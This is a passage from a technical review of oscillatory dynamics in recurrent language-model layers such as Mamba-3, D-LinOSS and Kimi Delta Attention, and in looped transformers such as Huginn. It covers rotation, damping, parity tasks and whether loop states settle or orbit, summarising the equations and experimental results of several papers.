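Here A is a negative number, and the layer computes the positive number Δ from the current token. With A = −1, the layer keeps about 90 per cent of the old state when Δ = 0.1 and about 14 per cent when Δ = 2. The fraction kept, α, always lies between 0 and 1, so the old state can only decay.

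One reason for the change was speed, because graphics chips handle the simpler matrices efficiently. Another, according to Lahoti and colleagues, was that complex numbers had not helped language models. *MIRA* (Luo, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists the eigenvalues, or poles as engineers call them, that popular recurrent designs allow. They are all real and positive in Mamba, RetNet, Gated DeltaNet and the earlier versions of RWKV.

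Luo and colleagues propose a design that also allows complex poles. On an artificial 200-step signal generated by a rule with complex poles, the design made smaller errors than Mamba, RWKV-7 or attention. In language models with 65 million parameters, versions with complex poles had lower perplexity than a version with only real poles. But the real-pole version also chained fewer recurrent stages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation.

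Mamba-3 brings rotation back. It treats the state as pairs of numbers, and at each token it shrinks every pair by a factor ρ and rotates it by an angle θ that depends on the token. The software does not need to rotate the stored state to do this. Write the rule for one pair as h_t = ρRh_{t−1} + b_t, where R is the rotation, taken here as the same at every token. If g_t is h_t turned back by t rotations, then

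g_t = ρg_{t−1} + R^(−t)b_t

The old part of g only decays, and the rotation is now applied to the vector that writes new information. Applying the same rotation to the vector that reads the state leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who recorded the stored numbers of a Mamba-3 layer while it received no new input would therefore see only decay, even though the equations describe a spiral. Rotary position encoding in transformers uses the same algebra, but its angles depend only on position.

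### Parity as half-turns

The parity task shows what is lost when the state can only decay. Lahoti and colleagues write the solution as

h_t = R(πx_t)h_{t−1}

where R(πx_t) turns the state by half a circle if the input bit x_t is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. For the input 1011, a state that starts at (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0), stays there, returns to (1, 0) and ends at (−1, 0). The negative sign means that the number of ones is odd. With an eigenvalue between 0 and 1, the state could shrink but never change sides.

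A half-turn is the same as a change of sign, so parity needs only a negative eigenvalue, not a complex pair. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the eigenvalue range of Mamba and of DeltaNet, a related design, to include negative values. Counting modulo 3 is harder because the natural solution rotates the state by 120 degrees for each unit counted, which requires a complex pair.

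Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones, with accuracy scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity, as did a version of Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. Mamba-2 scored 0.9, and Mamba-3 without rotation scored 2.3. A version of Mamba-3 whose rotation angles depended only on position scored 1.6, as expected, because it counts tokens instead of ones.

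On a long row of ones, the half-turn rule flips the state's sign at each step even though the input is constant. This internal oscillation would be undamped if ρ were exactly 1, but Mamba-3 keeps ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.999, the amplitude falls to 37 per cent of its initial value after 1,000 ones. The parity can still be read from the sign as long as other contributions to the state don't obscure it.

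Errors in the angle are more serious. If a network had learned to turn the state by 179.9 degrees instead of 180 for each 1, it would be 90 degrees off after 900 ones, and the state would no longer distinguish odd counts from even. The linear update does not correct these errors. The networks that Cabannes and colleagues trained avoid this problem by writing each running state into the text, which rounds it to exactly 0 or 1.

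### Oscillators that learn to lose energy

Mamba-3's designers added rotation to a model that could only decay. LinOSS, which Rusch and Rus introduced earlier, started from the opposite end, with oscillators that had no friction. Boyer and colleagues later gave these oscillators adjustable damping in a model called D-LinOSS. Its layers follow the equation

x″ = −Ax − Gx′ + Bu

where x is now the position of an oscillator, u is the input, A is the stiffness that sets the frequency and G is the damping. LinOSS is the case G = 0.

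A computer has to turn this equation into separate time steps, and in LinOSS the method it uses determines whether the oscillation fades. One method conserves energy, so all eigenvalues have size 1. The other loses energy and has the eigenvalues

(1 ± iγ)/(1 + γ²)

where γ is the length of a time step multiplied by √A. Their angle θ satisfies tan θ = γ, and their size is 1/√(1 + γ²), which equals cos θ. The speed of rotation therefore fixes the rate of decay. A state that turns 5 degrees per step keeps 99.6 per cent of its amplitude at each step, while one that turns 30 degrees keeps 86.6 per cent and is down to 18 per cent after a single turn. The network can't learn a fast oscillation that fades slowly, or a plain decay with no rotation at all.

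D-LinOSS learns G separately for each oscillator. As long as the eigenvalues are complex, their magnitude is 1/√(1 + G Δt), where Δt is the time step, so the network can learn damping and frequency independently. Boyer and colleagues prove that its eigenvalues can reach every point inside the unit circle. They also tested both models on a system with the single eigenvalue 0.8, which neither version of LinOSS can represent exactly. The dissipative version's errors were 10 times as large as those of D-LinOSS, and the energy-conserving version's were about 31 times as large.

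Damping is useful because it makes old inputs fade from the state. An undamped oscillator retains every input. If its inputs are random with a typical size of 1, the accumulated noise reaches about 100 after 10,000 steps. With a multiplier of 0.99, the noise levels off at about 7, and recent inputs can still be distinguished from it.

On real data the benefit was smaller. Average accuracy on six classification datasets rose from 67.8 per cent with the better version of LinOSS to 68.0 with D-LinOSS. The error in estimating heart rate from wearable sensors fell from 6.4 to 6.16, although the new results varied by 0.73 between training runs. In weather forecasting the error fell from 0.508 to 0.486. Boyer and colleagues did not test language, where the fixed coefficients of D-LinOSS would be a handicap.

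### Mamba-3 as a damped spring

Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, show that Mamba-3's update is also a damped oscillator in disguise. If a token takes time Δ, let a = −ln ρ/Δ be the decay rate and ν = θ/Δ the speed of rotation. One coordinate H of the rotating pair then obeys

H″ + 2aH′ + (a² + ν²)H = 0

This is the equation of a spring with friction. Its damping ratio is

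ζ = a/√(a² + ν²)

A spring with ζ below 1 is underdamped and swings past its resting position several times. A spring with ζ equal to 1 (critically damped) or above 1 (overdamped) returns to rest without oscillating. Any rotation makes ζ less than 1, so Mamba-3 is always underdamped when it rotates. With ρ = 0.9 and θ = 30 degrees, ζ is about 0.2.

The match is exact for a single token, but the next token brings a new ρ and θ, which amounts to replacing the spring mid-swing. Because ρ is below 1, the spring always loses energy, so under constant input the oscillation is damped rather than self-sustained.

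To test whether the oscillation matters, Liang and Song built variants with the same number of state coordinates but different damping. The scores are again scaled accuracies:

| Variant | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdamped (Mamba-3) | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |
| Critically damped | 3.22 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Overdamped | 3.27 | 0.58 | 81.60 |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |

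The parity result is expected, because the critically damped and overdamped variants have only positive real multipliers and so cannot change the sign of the state. But this doesn't show that parity needs rotation, since Gated DeltaNet solves it with negative real eigenvalues. The result on counting modulo 3 is better evidence for rotation. The arithmetic scores are harder to interpret, because one of the non-oscillating variants scored 80 points more than the other, though neither can rotate the state.

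### Does the rotation help with language?

Liang and Song also trained language models with and without rotation on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in contexts of about 2,000 tokens. Rotation lowered perplexity on the same kind of text only slightly, from 16.32 to 16.18 in models with 187 million parameters and from 12.68 to 12.60 in models with 444 million. On books, in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, the models with rotation had lower perplexity at both sizes, and at the larger size the gap was wider in longer contexts.

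On LongBench-E, a set of tasks with long inputs, rotation lowered the average score from 9.76 to 9.53 in the smaller model and raised it from 10.61 to 13.22 in the larger one. All of that gain came from five of the thirteen tasks, three that supply worked examples and two on computer code. With rotation, the larger model did worse on two artificial retrieval tasks. All of these scores are low, and two model sizes are too few to establish that the benefit grows with scale.

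Removing the rotation from a finished model does far more damage. Liang and Song took Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters and changed the angles while leaving the decay alone. The table shows how many times the perplexity on books increased in the standard version:

| Change | Context of 2,000 tokens | Context of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Angles shuffled among the pairs | 2.4 | 7.3 |
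| Angles set to zero | 3.2 | 41 |
| Direction of rotation reversed | 7.2 | 74 |
| Decay factors shuffled instead | 5.4 | 6.1 |

These figures show that the trained model relies on its angles. They don't show that a language model needs them, because the models that Liang and Song trained without rotation from the start stayed stable at 64,000 tokens. A model that has learned to write and read in rotating coordinates will fail when the rotation stops.

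An experiment on the last 100 tokens of a long text supports this reading. Perplexity rose ninefold when Liang and Song removed the rotation from only the vectors that write into the state, and twelvefold when they removed it from only the vectors that read the state. Removing it from both only doubled the perplexity, presumably because the writing and reading vectors then matched again.

Rotation may also limit how large the state grows. If every token adds the same vector and ρ is 0.99, the state without rotation grows to 100 times the length of that vector. With a rotation of 30 degrees per token, successive contributions point in different directions and largely cancel, so the state levels off at about 1.9 times that length. The measured effect was much weaker. At 64,000 tokens, setting the angles to zero increased the typical size of the state from 7.6 to 9.4.

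This means the oscillation could be useful even if it does not last. A rotation that fades within a few hundred tokens can still keep old and new information apart during that time. The angles change with the text, so the regular waves that Liang and Song plotted while a model read ordinary language do not show how the model would behave under constant input.

### The recurrent layers in current open models

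Most large open models with recurrent layers combine them with attention, which is better at retrieving exact details from earlier text. In many of these models, the recurrent layers use the delta rule, and each layer's state is a matrix that stores values under keys. For each token, the layer looks up the value stored under the token's key, subtracts it from the new value and adds a fraction β of the difference under the same key. If the key k has length 1, this multiplies the part of the old state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged.

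Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the whole state by a decay factor α, so the eigenvalues are α(1 − β) and α. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay factor for each row of the state, and *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) gives their range as above 0 and up to 1. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Complex KDA* that these unequal factors do not allow rotation. The update is a product HD of two symmetric matrices, where H is the delta-rule part and D holds the decay factors. HD has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix D^(1/2)HD^(1/2), so they are all real.

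Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is built on Kimi Delta Attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 attention layers in its released configuration. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same two layer types in a three-to-one ratio. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family uses Gated DeltaNet, with full attention in every fourth layer. Siems and colleagues list the model in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) as also using Gated DeltaNet. *M²RNN* (2026) cites production models from NVIDIA and IBM as examples of the use of Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and their variants.

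| Recurrent layer | Open models that use it | Eigenvalues of one update | Response to a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | Kimi K3, AliceAI 80B | Real, from 0 to 1 | Decay |
| Gated DeltaNet, standard range | Qwen3.5 | Real, from 0 to 1 | Decay |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended range | Olmo Hybrid | Real, from −1 to 1 | Decay or alternation |

In their usual form, the recurrent layers of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 cannot produce even a damped oscillation when the same token repeats. Olmo Hybrid doubles β, so β ranges from 0 to 2 and 1 − β can be negative. If β is 1.8, α is 1 and the layer keeps receiving the same key and value, the stored value alternates above and below the correct one with a period of two tokens, and gradually settles there. Starting from zero, it is 1.8, 0.36, 1.51 and 0.59 times the correct value after the first four tokens.

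The attention layers in these hybrids also pass information only upwards, so they do not add a loop. If the text is one token repeated, the activations should therefore settle.

When a text repeats in a longer cycle, the eigenvalues of the single-token updates are no longer enough to determine whether the state oscillates. For example, three tokens might have keys at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane, with β = 1 and no decay. Each update has the eigenvalues 0 and 1, but the three updates together have an eigenvalue of −1/8, so one component of the state changes sign and shrinks to an eighth of its size with each cycle. This oscillation comes from the repetition in the text.

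Models that can learn negative eigenvalues do not always do so. The main model in *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) did not, but a small model of human movement in *Sonata* (2026) did. Restricting the *Sonata* model to positive eigenvalues lowered its prediction error during training from 0.034 to 0.030 but made its internal representations less useful for distinguishing patients from healthy people. Prediction error alone may therefore not show what negative eigenvalues contribute.

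Many of these layers also start training with a short memory. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) points out that Kimi Delta Attention starts with small decay factors, whose product soon approaches zero. With a factor of 0.5, about a thousandth of the state remains after ten tokens. Training can lengthen this memory, but an oscillation would need factors very close to 1 to last through a long text.

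### A wave that continues after the input stops

Siems and colleagues found that a small change lets Kimi Delta Attention rotate its state. They allow negative decay factors down to −1 and values of β up to 2. With β = 2, the delta rule reflects the state in one line, and a decay factor of −1 reflects it in another, which together make a rotation. Both extensions are necessary, and each block of the state can rotate in only one plane per token.

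They trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters in this extended form. Complex eigenvalues appeared early in training, mostly in the first two layers, although the decay factors had started close to 1. The model averaged 54.06 per cent on standard language tasks, compared with 54.09 for the ordinary version. It evidently learned to rotate its state, but it is unclear what the rotation does.

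The audio experiment by Siems and colleagues comes closest to a direct test for sustained oscillation. Single-layer models received half a bar of a synthetic rhythm, followed by zeros, and had to continue the rhythm. Their outputs were not fed back as inputs, so any rhythm that lasted had to come from the state or from a position signal. The researchers note that earlier audio experiments with Mamba had fed predictions back, which can make the dynamics nonlinear.

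Only the version with both extensions continued the wave accurately. The training sequences were at most 136 steps long, and at 264 steps its error was still about 1.2 per cent of the signal's amplitude, compared with about 72 per cent for a transformer. A GRU, a nonlinear recurrent network with gates, was the most accurate. It may have learned an attracting cycle that corrects its own errors, which the linear state cannot do, but no experiment disturbed the models to test this.

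The experiment is also too short to distinguish a lasting rotation from a slowly fading one. If each step multiplied the amplitude by 0.99995, the amplitude would fall by only about 1.3 per cent over 264 steps, but by more than 99 per cent over 100,000.

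## Looped transformers: settling and orbiting before a token is emitted

A state-space layer updates its state linearly, so nothing in it fixes the amplitude of an oscillation. A looped transformer repeatedly passes its state through nonlinear attention, feedforward and normalisation layers, with the same weights and input each time, so it could have a true limit cycle. But the loop usually runs for only a few dozen iterations before the model emits a token, and then it starts over.

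### The loop in Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its eight layers form three groups. The first two layers, the prelude P, turn the text x into vectors e. The next four form the shared block R, which the model repeats r times. The last two, the coda C, turn the final state into next-token probabilities p:

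e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

The starting state s₀ consists of random numbers. At each iteration, the input enters the loop again through a learned matrix that combines the 5,280 numbers of a token's state with the 5,280 numbers of its vector in e. With 32 iterations, the model performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations using its eight layers.

During training, the number of iterations varied randomly, averaging about 32, and the training objective did not require the state to settle. The trained model depends heavily on the loop. With 32 iterations, it correctly answered 35 to 42 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, depending on how strictly the answers were graded, and with a single iteration it answered none correctly.

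An earlier training run had failed because the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so one iteration performed as well as 32. Such a model could not oscillate, because each iteration would give practically the same result whatever state it received. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the number of the current iteration, but those models did not work beyond their training depth. Leaving the number out also makes the loop easier to interpret, since an iteration counter could drive an oscillation, as a position signal can.

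### What happens to an orbit at the next token

Huginn draws a new random state for each new token. An orbit that takes ten iterations per turn completes about three turns in a normal run. The coda then reads the state at whatever phase it has reached, and the orbit ends.

The key–value cache does keep a record of each token's orbit. The standard cache has separate entries for every iteration, so a new token at iteration 5 reads what earlier tokens wrote at iteration 5. An earlier token's orbit can therefore act on the new token as a periodic input, but this input is a replay of fixed length that the new token cannot alter.

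Geiping and colleagues also tested starting each token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of restarting it. The number of layers then no longer limits how long an oscillation could last, as with Coconut's continuous thoughts. Huginn needed no further training for this change, and its predictions stopped changing one or two iterations sooner on average.

Such a small saving is plausible if the state settles quickly. If each iteration halves the distance to the fixed point, starting twice as close saves one iteration and starting four times as close saves two. The result doesn't show whether an orbit would continue across tokens, because the measurement only counts iterations. One could test this by feeding the model the same token repeatedly, letting the state carry over, and checking whether the orbit's phase carries over too.

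### Settling, orbiting and drifting

Geiping and colleagues ran the loop for 128 iterations and measured how far each state was from the final one. For many tokens the distance fell steadily, but for others, such as the word "school" in one question, it fell and then rose again.

They also projected the states onto the six directions in which they varied most. Many tokens moved to a fixed point. The token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette circled in all three pairs of directions, and the token "wrong" in another text drifted along a line. Smooth signals can produce waves in such projections without oscillating, but the distances do not depend on a projection. The same kinds of path appeared from different random starting states, as expected if the orbits attract.

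These were selected examples. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted how often Huginn orbits on all the GSM8K test questions. They compared each state with the state after 128 iterations, removed any steady trend from the similarities and searched the remainder for a regular wave. The result depended on the instructions that came before the question:

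| Text before the question | Tokens that orbit | Questions with an orbiting token |
|---|---|---|
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.13% | 2.50% |
| Padding tokens of the same length | 0.02% | 0.23% |
| None | 0.01% | 0.53% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.00% | 0.38% |

Geiping and colleagues had plotted orbits using the long description, so their examples came from the most favourable of the four conditions. Padding of the same length produced far fewer orbits, which suggests that the description's content matters as well as its length.

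The method misses small orbits. It classifies a token as settled if its cosine similarity to the final state is at least 0.95 in 90 per cent of the iterations. A circular orbit whose radius is less than about 16 per cent of its centre's distance from the origin always passes this test. The figures are therefore counts of large orbits, and Blayney and colleagues warn that they chose the thresholds by eye. The method can also mistake a slowly fading oscillation for a lasting orbit, because 128 iterations are too few to exclude a slow fade.

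Blayney and colleagues then compared four models over 128 iterations on 256 of the questions:

| Model | Layers in the loop | Usual iterations in training | Input re-injected | Behaviour over 128 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | Drifts |

Retrofitted Llama is a Llama model with one billion parameters that researchers converted into a looped model. Orbits were even rarer in it than in Huginn. Without instructions, the method found an orbit in one question, or 0.08 per cent of the total.

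Ouro's steps also became smaller, although its state did not settle. Shrinking steps are weak evidence of settling, because steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero but can still move a state any distance. Ouro's drift may matter little in normal use, since it was trained with four iterations, far fewer than 128.

### Updates that shrink and turn

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) measured the direction of the updates as well as their size. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 with loops at three places in its stack. The updates shrank rapidly within 5 to 10 iterations. In later stages of training, the cosine of the angle between successive updates settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or turns of 49 to 60 degrees.

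This is the same measure as Anderson's coherence, applied to loop iterations instead of tokens. Unrelated states would give about −0.5, so the positive values suggest a smooth path. If the motion were entirely a rotation in one plane, a full turn would take six or seven iterations. However, the cosine is an average over tokens, so a mixture of tokens that move straight ahead and tokens that turn sharply could produce the same value.

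Pappone and colleagues describe the path as a spiral. A spiral with shrinking steps is a damped oscillation. They also write that rotation can keep the steps small but nonzero, which would make the path a sustained orbit, but averages from one small model are not enough to establish a sustained orbit.

They used the turning to decide when to stop the loop. Their rule stops it once the difference between two successive updates has been small twice in a row. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly affected the predictions. On a steady orbit, however, the rule might never stop the loop. If successive updates have equal length and turn by 60 degrees, the difference between them is as long as the updates, so it becomes small only if they do.

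### A cycle that comes from the layers

Blayney and colleagues use "cyclic" in a different sense. They describe looped models as having cyclic fixed points, with the state following a constant cyclic trajectory. This cycle runs through the layers of the block, and the state at any given layer does not change from one loop to the next.

Suppose the block consists of layers B₁ to B_k, and running all of them returns the state X to itself. Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Running B₂ to B_k on Y produces X, and B₁ then turns X back into Y, so Y is a fixed point of the same loop started at the second layer. By the same argument, every other layer has its own fixed state, and these states generally differ.

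A two-layer block acting on a single number shows the effect. The first layer adds 6 and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the values after each layer are 6, 3, 9, 4.5, 10.5 and 5.25, and they approach an alternation between 12 and 6. Once they are close to it, recording every layer gives 12, 6, 12, 6, while recording only the end of each loop gives a constant 6.

By the criteria used here, this is a driven oscillation, because the alternation comes from applying two different layers in turn. The loop's own multiplier is 0.5, so a disturbance decays without oscillating. If a disturbance raises the 12 to 14, the next values are 7, 13, 6.5 and 12.5, and the high value still comes after the first layer. Unlike in a limit cycle, a disturbance can't shift the phase, because the order of the layers sets it.

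Blayney and colleagues prove that when the state settles, attention must settle too. In the models measured, each layer's attention pattern was closely similar across loops. This was broadly true even for the question that produced the largest orbit in Huginn. A token whose state orbits has one rhythm that repeats every loop and a slower one that spans several loops, and only the slower one could be a self-sustained oscillation.

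### Why re-injecting the input helps

Of the four models, only Ouro does not re-inject its input. Labovich (2026) explains in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that re-injection lets the input affect where a loop settles. Repeating the rule h′ = 0.5h + 2 leads to 4 from every starting value, so an input used only to set the starting value would have no effect on the final state. If the rule includes the input e, as in h′ = 0.5h + e, the state settles at 2e.

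Larger networks without re-injection can have several fixed points, but Labovich proves that these are isolated for almost all choices of weights, so the input can only determine which point in a fixed set the network reaches. With re-injection and normalisation after every iteration, the fixed points can attract nearby states and move smoothly as the input changes. In Labovich's experiments, small loops without re-injection were trained on running sums of 32-bit sequences and solved none of the 512-bit test cases.

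Blayney and colleagues found a similar difference in 12-layer blocks with random weights. With re-injection, most types of normalisation led to a fixed point, although Ouro's did not. Without re-injection, none of the blocks was stable. With one type of normalisation, the block appeared to settle because its state hardly changed direction, but the length of the state kept growing.

They explain part of this by separating the update into a linear and a nonlinear part:

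x′ = Ax + Be + N(x, e)

Without re-injection, A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1. With re-injection, A is part of the matrix that combines the state with the input. If its entries are random with standard deviation σ and the state has D numbers, the spectral radius approaches σ√D as D grows. A common choice for a matrix of this shape is σ = √(2/(3D)), which gives a spectral radius of about 0.82. In three trained models with retrofitted loops, the spectral radius was between 0.45 and 0.52.

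A controlled experiment by Blayney and colleagues supports the role of A. They replaced A with a single number in a small Parcae model and trained versions with different values, using at most 16 iterations. When run for longer, the version with 0.25 remained stable, but the state of the version with 1.0 kept growing and its predictions became worse.

### When the linear part shrinks but the state keeps moving

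A linear part with a spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee that the state settles, because the nonlinear part can keep it moving. Take the rule

h′ = 0.5h − 3 tanh(h)

The linear part alone would halve h at every step. But near 0, tanh(h) is close to h, so each step multiplies h by about 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.25, 0.61, −1.32, 1.94 and −1.91, and ends up alternating between about 1.915 and −1.915. Nearby states converge to this cycle because each step shrinks a small error in the amplitude to a quarter of its size.

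The linear part does limit how far the state can go. If it multiplies lengths by at most ρ, and the nonlinear part never adds a vector longer than M, then

‖h_t‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖h₀‖ + M(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

In the example, M is 3 and ρ is 0.5, so the state eventually stays within 6 of the origin. Buehlmaier uses the same inequality to prove that the state of a looped transformer stays bounded. There, ρ is the carry, the share of the previous state that each iteration retains. The proof also shows that at least one fixed point exists. In the example, the fixed point is 0, but it repels nearby states.

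The condition is not necessary for a stable fixed point either. The rule h′ = 1.2h − tanh(h) has a linear part above 1, but its multiplier at 0 is 0.2. States that start near 0 settle there, while those that start beyond about 5 grow without limit.

Buehlmaier tested how often this matters in a small variant of Parcae with random weights and a sequence of 16 tokens. With a carry of 0.3 or 0.5, one of ten initialisations had not settled after 20,000 iterations. With a carry between 0.7 and 0.95, two of ten had not. A larger test used a carry of 0.9 and 100 initialisations at each width:

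| Numbers per token | Settled | Still slowing down | Not settling | Average iterations to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75 | 8 | 17 | 1,200 |
| 64 | 76 | 4 | 20 | 1,700 |
| 128 | 73 | 8 | 19 | 3,300 |
| 256 | 61 | 10 | 29 | 4,800 |

In the ten-initialisation test, the states that did not settle stayed bounded, and their relative change per iteration levelled off at between 0.01% and 10%. Some may be on limit cycles, but Buehlmaier did not determine whether the motion repeats. They might also still settle with more iterations. Because these networks had random weights, the fractions do not predict how often trained models orbit.

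In every network that settled, the multipliers at the fixed point were below 1. The average spectral radius rose from 0.84 at a carry of 0.3 to 0.99 at 0.95, which means slower settling. Some of this slowness is unavoidable because the carry is itself one of the multipliers. If one adds the same amount to every number in a token's state, layer normalisation removes the change before the block can respond to it, so only the carry acts on the disturbance.

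Training can make the fixed point more stable without making it useful. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol across six positions in eight iterations, and the model's spectral radius fell from 0.84 to 0.72 during training. The trained model computed the answer before reaching its fixed point, but lost it by the time it converged. It was always correct after eight iterations, but only 42 per cent of the time after ten, and its accuracy was at chance from twelve onwards.

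### What normalisation does to a rotation

Normalisation can stop a rotating state from growing without stopping its rotation. The matrix of the two-unit tanh network described earlier turns a state by 26.6 degrees and multiplies its length by 1.118. If each step then divides the result by its length instead of applying tanh, the state stays on a circle of radius 1 and keeps turning by 26.6 degrees per step. A disturbance to its length disappears in one step.

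*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) analyses rotations of this kind and shows that normalisation reduces their multipliers to a magnitude of at most 1. These multipliers can't be interpreted as they would be at a fixed point, because the state never rests at one. In the example, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are 0 and about 0.894 at every position on the circle. At a fixed point, these values would mean decay without rotation, but here the state circles forever.

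The Lyapunov exponent avoids this problem because it follows small differences along the whole path. It is 0 on this circle and would be negative if the state settled.

Re-injecting an input can stop the rotation and turn the orbit into a fixed point, but a weak input may fail to do so. Suppose each step adds a constant vector c to the rotated state before normalising it. If c is shorter than 0.5, every step still moves the state forwards around the circle, although unevenly. If c is longer than 0.5, the state can settle in a direction where the pull of c exactly cancels the turn. At a length of 0.6, the multiplier along the circle is 0.75, so small disturbances die out.

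Tomihari and Karakida also trained looped attention networks to solve Sudoku puzzles. In networks with normalisation, the Lyapunov exponents clustered around zero, and only these networks reached high accuracy. Networks with symmetric weights, whose updates are designed to lower an energy, had negative exponents and were less accurate.

The largest exponents in the successful networks were about 0.1. At that rate, a small difference grows by about 10 per cent per iteration, or fivefold over the 16 iterations used in training. Values near zero do not show that the state oscillates, because very slow settling would give a value just below zero. A short run can also give a positive exponent if differences grow temporarily before decaying. These networks also had no feedforward layers, position signals or masking of later tokens, so the result may not carry over to language models such as Huginn.

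### Tokens that settle at different times

In a looped language model with causal attention, each token has its own multipliers. Buehlmaier proves that, together, these are the multipliers of the whole state, because no token can affect an earlier one. An orbit at one token can still drive later tokens.

If several tokens in a text orbit in Huginn, the later ones may orbit only because an earlier one does. This can't explain the first orbiting token, because all the tokens before it have settled. Its own update must produce the motion while its input stays the same, which makes it the best candidate for a self-sustained oscillation. Confirming this would require running the loop for much longer than 128 iterations and checking that the amplitude recovers after a disturbance.

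Tokens do not settle in the order of the text. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2 per cent per iteration and stayed below that limit. Some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and the iteration at which it settled was only 0.14. A token can evidently come close to rest while earlier tokens are still changing, presumably if it attends to them only weakly.

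The 2 per cent limit can also hide slow orbits. An orbit that takes 42 iterations per turn, like the one in Kim's small model, would count as settled if its radius were less than about 13 per cent of the state's length.

A token's identity does not determine how quickly it settles. Geiping and colleagues found that the three identical dots of an ellipsis behaved differently, and that settling was especially slow at the key part of a question and at the start of the answer. When they stopped the loop as soon as the predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing, questions about moral scenarios took on average 3.5 more iterations than high-school mathematics. Even when the predictions are stable, the state could keep circling in directions that barely affect the coda's output.

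Whether states settle also depends on how a model was trained. Huang and colleagues compared models trained with five iterations and then run for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25 per cent when training had adjusted the weights using all five iterations, but by at most 2 per cent when it had used only the last two.

Settling also allows a smaller cache. If earlier tokens have reached their fixed points, the cache needs only their final keys and values instead of a set for every iteration. Huang and colleagues report that this shortcut barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, while Ouro's accuracy collapses. An orbiting token has no final value, so what the cache stored would depend on the phase at which the loop stopped. The small change in Huginn's accuracy therefore suggests that its orbits are either as rare as the counts indicate or have little effect on later tokens.

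## Whether oscillation in looped models helps them reason

A looped transformer can learn its task perfectly and still have states that never settle. The clearest example is the small network in which Kim found a Neimark–Sacker crossing. It decides whether a number h, the evidence, is positive or negative. In some trials the evidence disappears partway through, and the network must retain its decision. Kim trained fifteen networks, varying the starting weights and the share of trials in which the evidence disappears. All reached an accuracy of 1.000 on new trials.

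Internally the networks differed. Kim followed the fixed point for one decision while increasing the evidence for the other. In a set of ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, there were four outcomes:

| Class | Fate of the fixed point | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | Merges with an unstable fixed point and vanishes | 5 |
| Neimark–Sacker | Remains but becomes unstable, and the state circulates | 1 |
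| Rigid | Stays stable over the whole range tested | 1 |
| Monostable | No second stable decision to follow | 3 |

In the network with the crossing, the fixed point became unstable at h = 0.0386. Above that value the state circulated at about 42 iterations per turn, and it stayed bounded up to h = 0.0497. Kim followed the state for up to 250,000 iterations, or nearly 6,000 turns.

An orbit can survive training, but accuracy does not require one, since the other nine networks were just as accurate without it. The orbit may not contribute to accuracy in the network that has it, because it surrounds the decision that the evidence contradicts, and a state on the orbit has not yet moved to the correct decision.

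Training also did not seem to favor or disfavor the orbit. Eight of the ten networks were in their final class by training step 250, although their errors later shrank by another factor of 4 to 24. One network entered the Neimark–Sacker class later, and none moved directly between that class and the fold.

The class does affect how long a decision takes. In a fold network, if the evidence exceeds the critical value by ε, the number of iterations the state takes to leave the wrong decision is proportional to 1/√ε, so cutting the excess to a quarter doubles the time. When problems are evenly spread in difficulty, the share still unsolved after N iterations falls as 1/N², which Kim confirmed on 84,000 problems. The rule fails in the network with the orbit, where the state begins to escape only when the evidence is 29 per cent above the crossing.

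These networks are tiny, with a state of 16 numbers, and their task is a single yes-or-no decision. Bounded motion over 250,000 iterations also does not prove that the orbit repeats or recovers from a disturbance.

### Oscillations that delay settling

Larger looped models oscillate near the solutions of puzzles. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, introduced FPRM, a looped transformer with 7 million parameters that keeps iterating until its state has almost stopped changing. On some inputs the state instead oscillated within a small region, so the model had no reason to stop. Their remedy is to take only part of each step:

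z′ = ηF(z) + (1 − η)z

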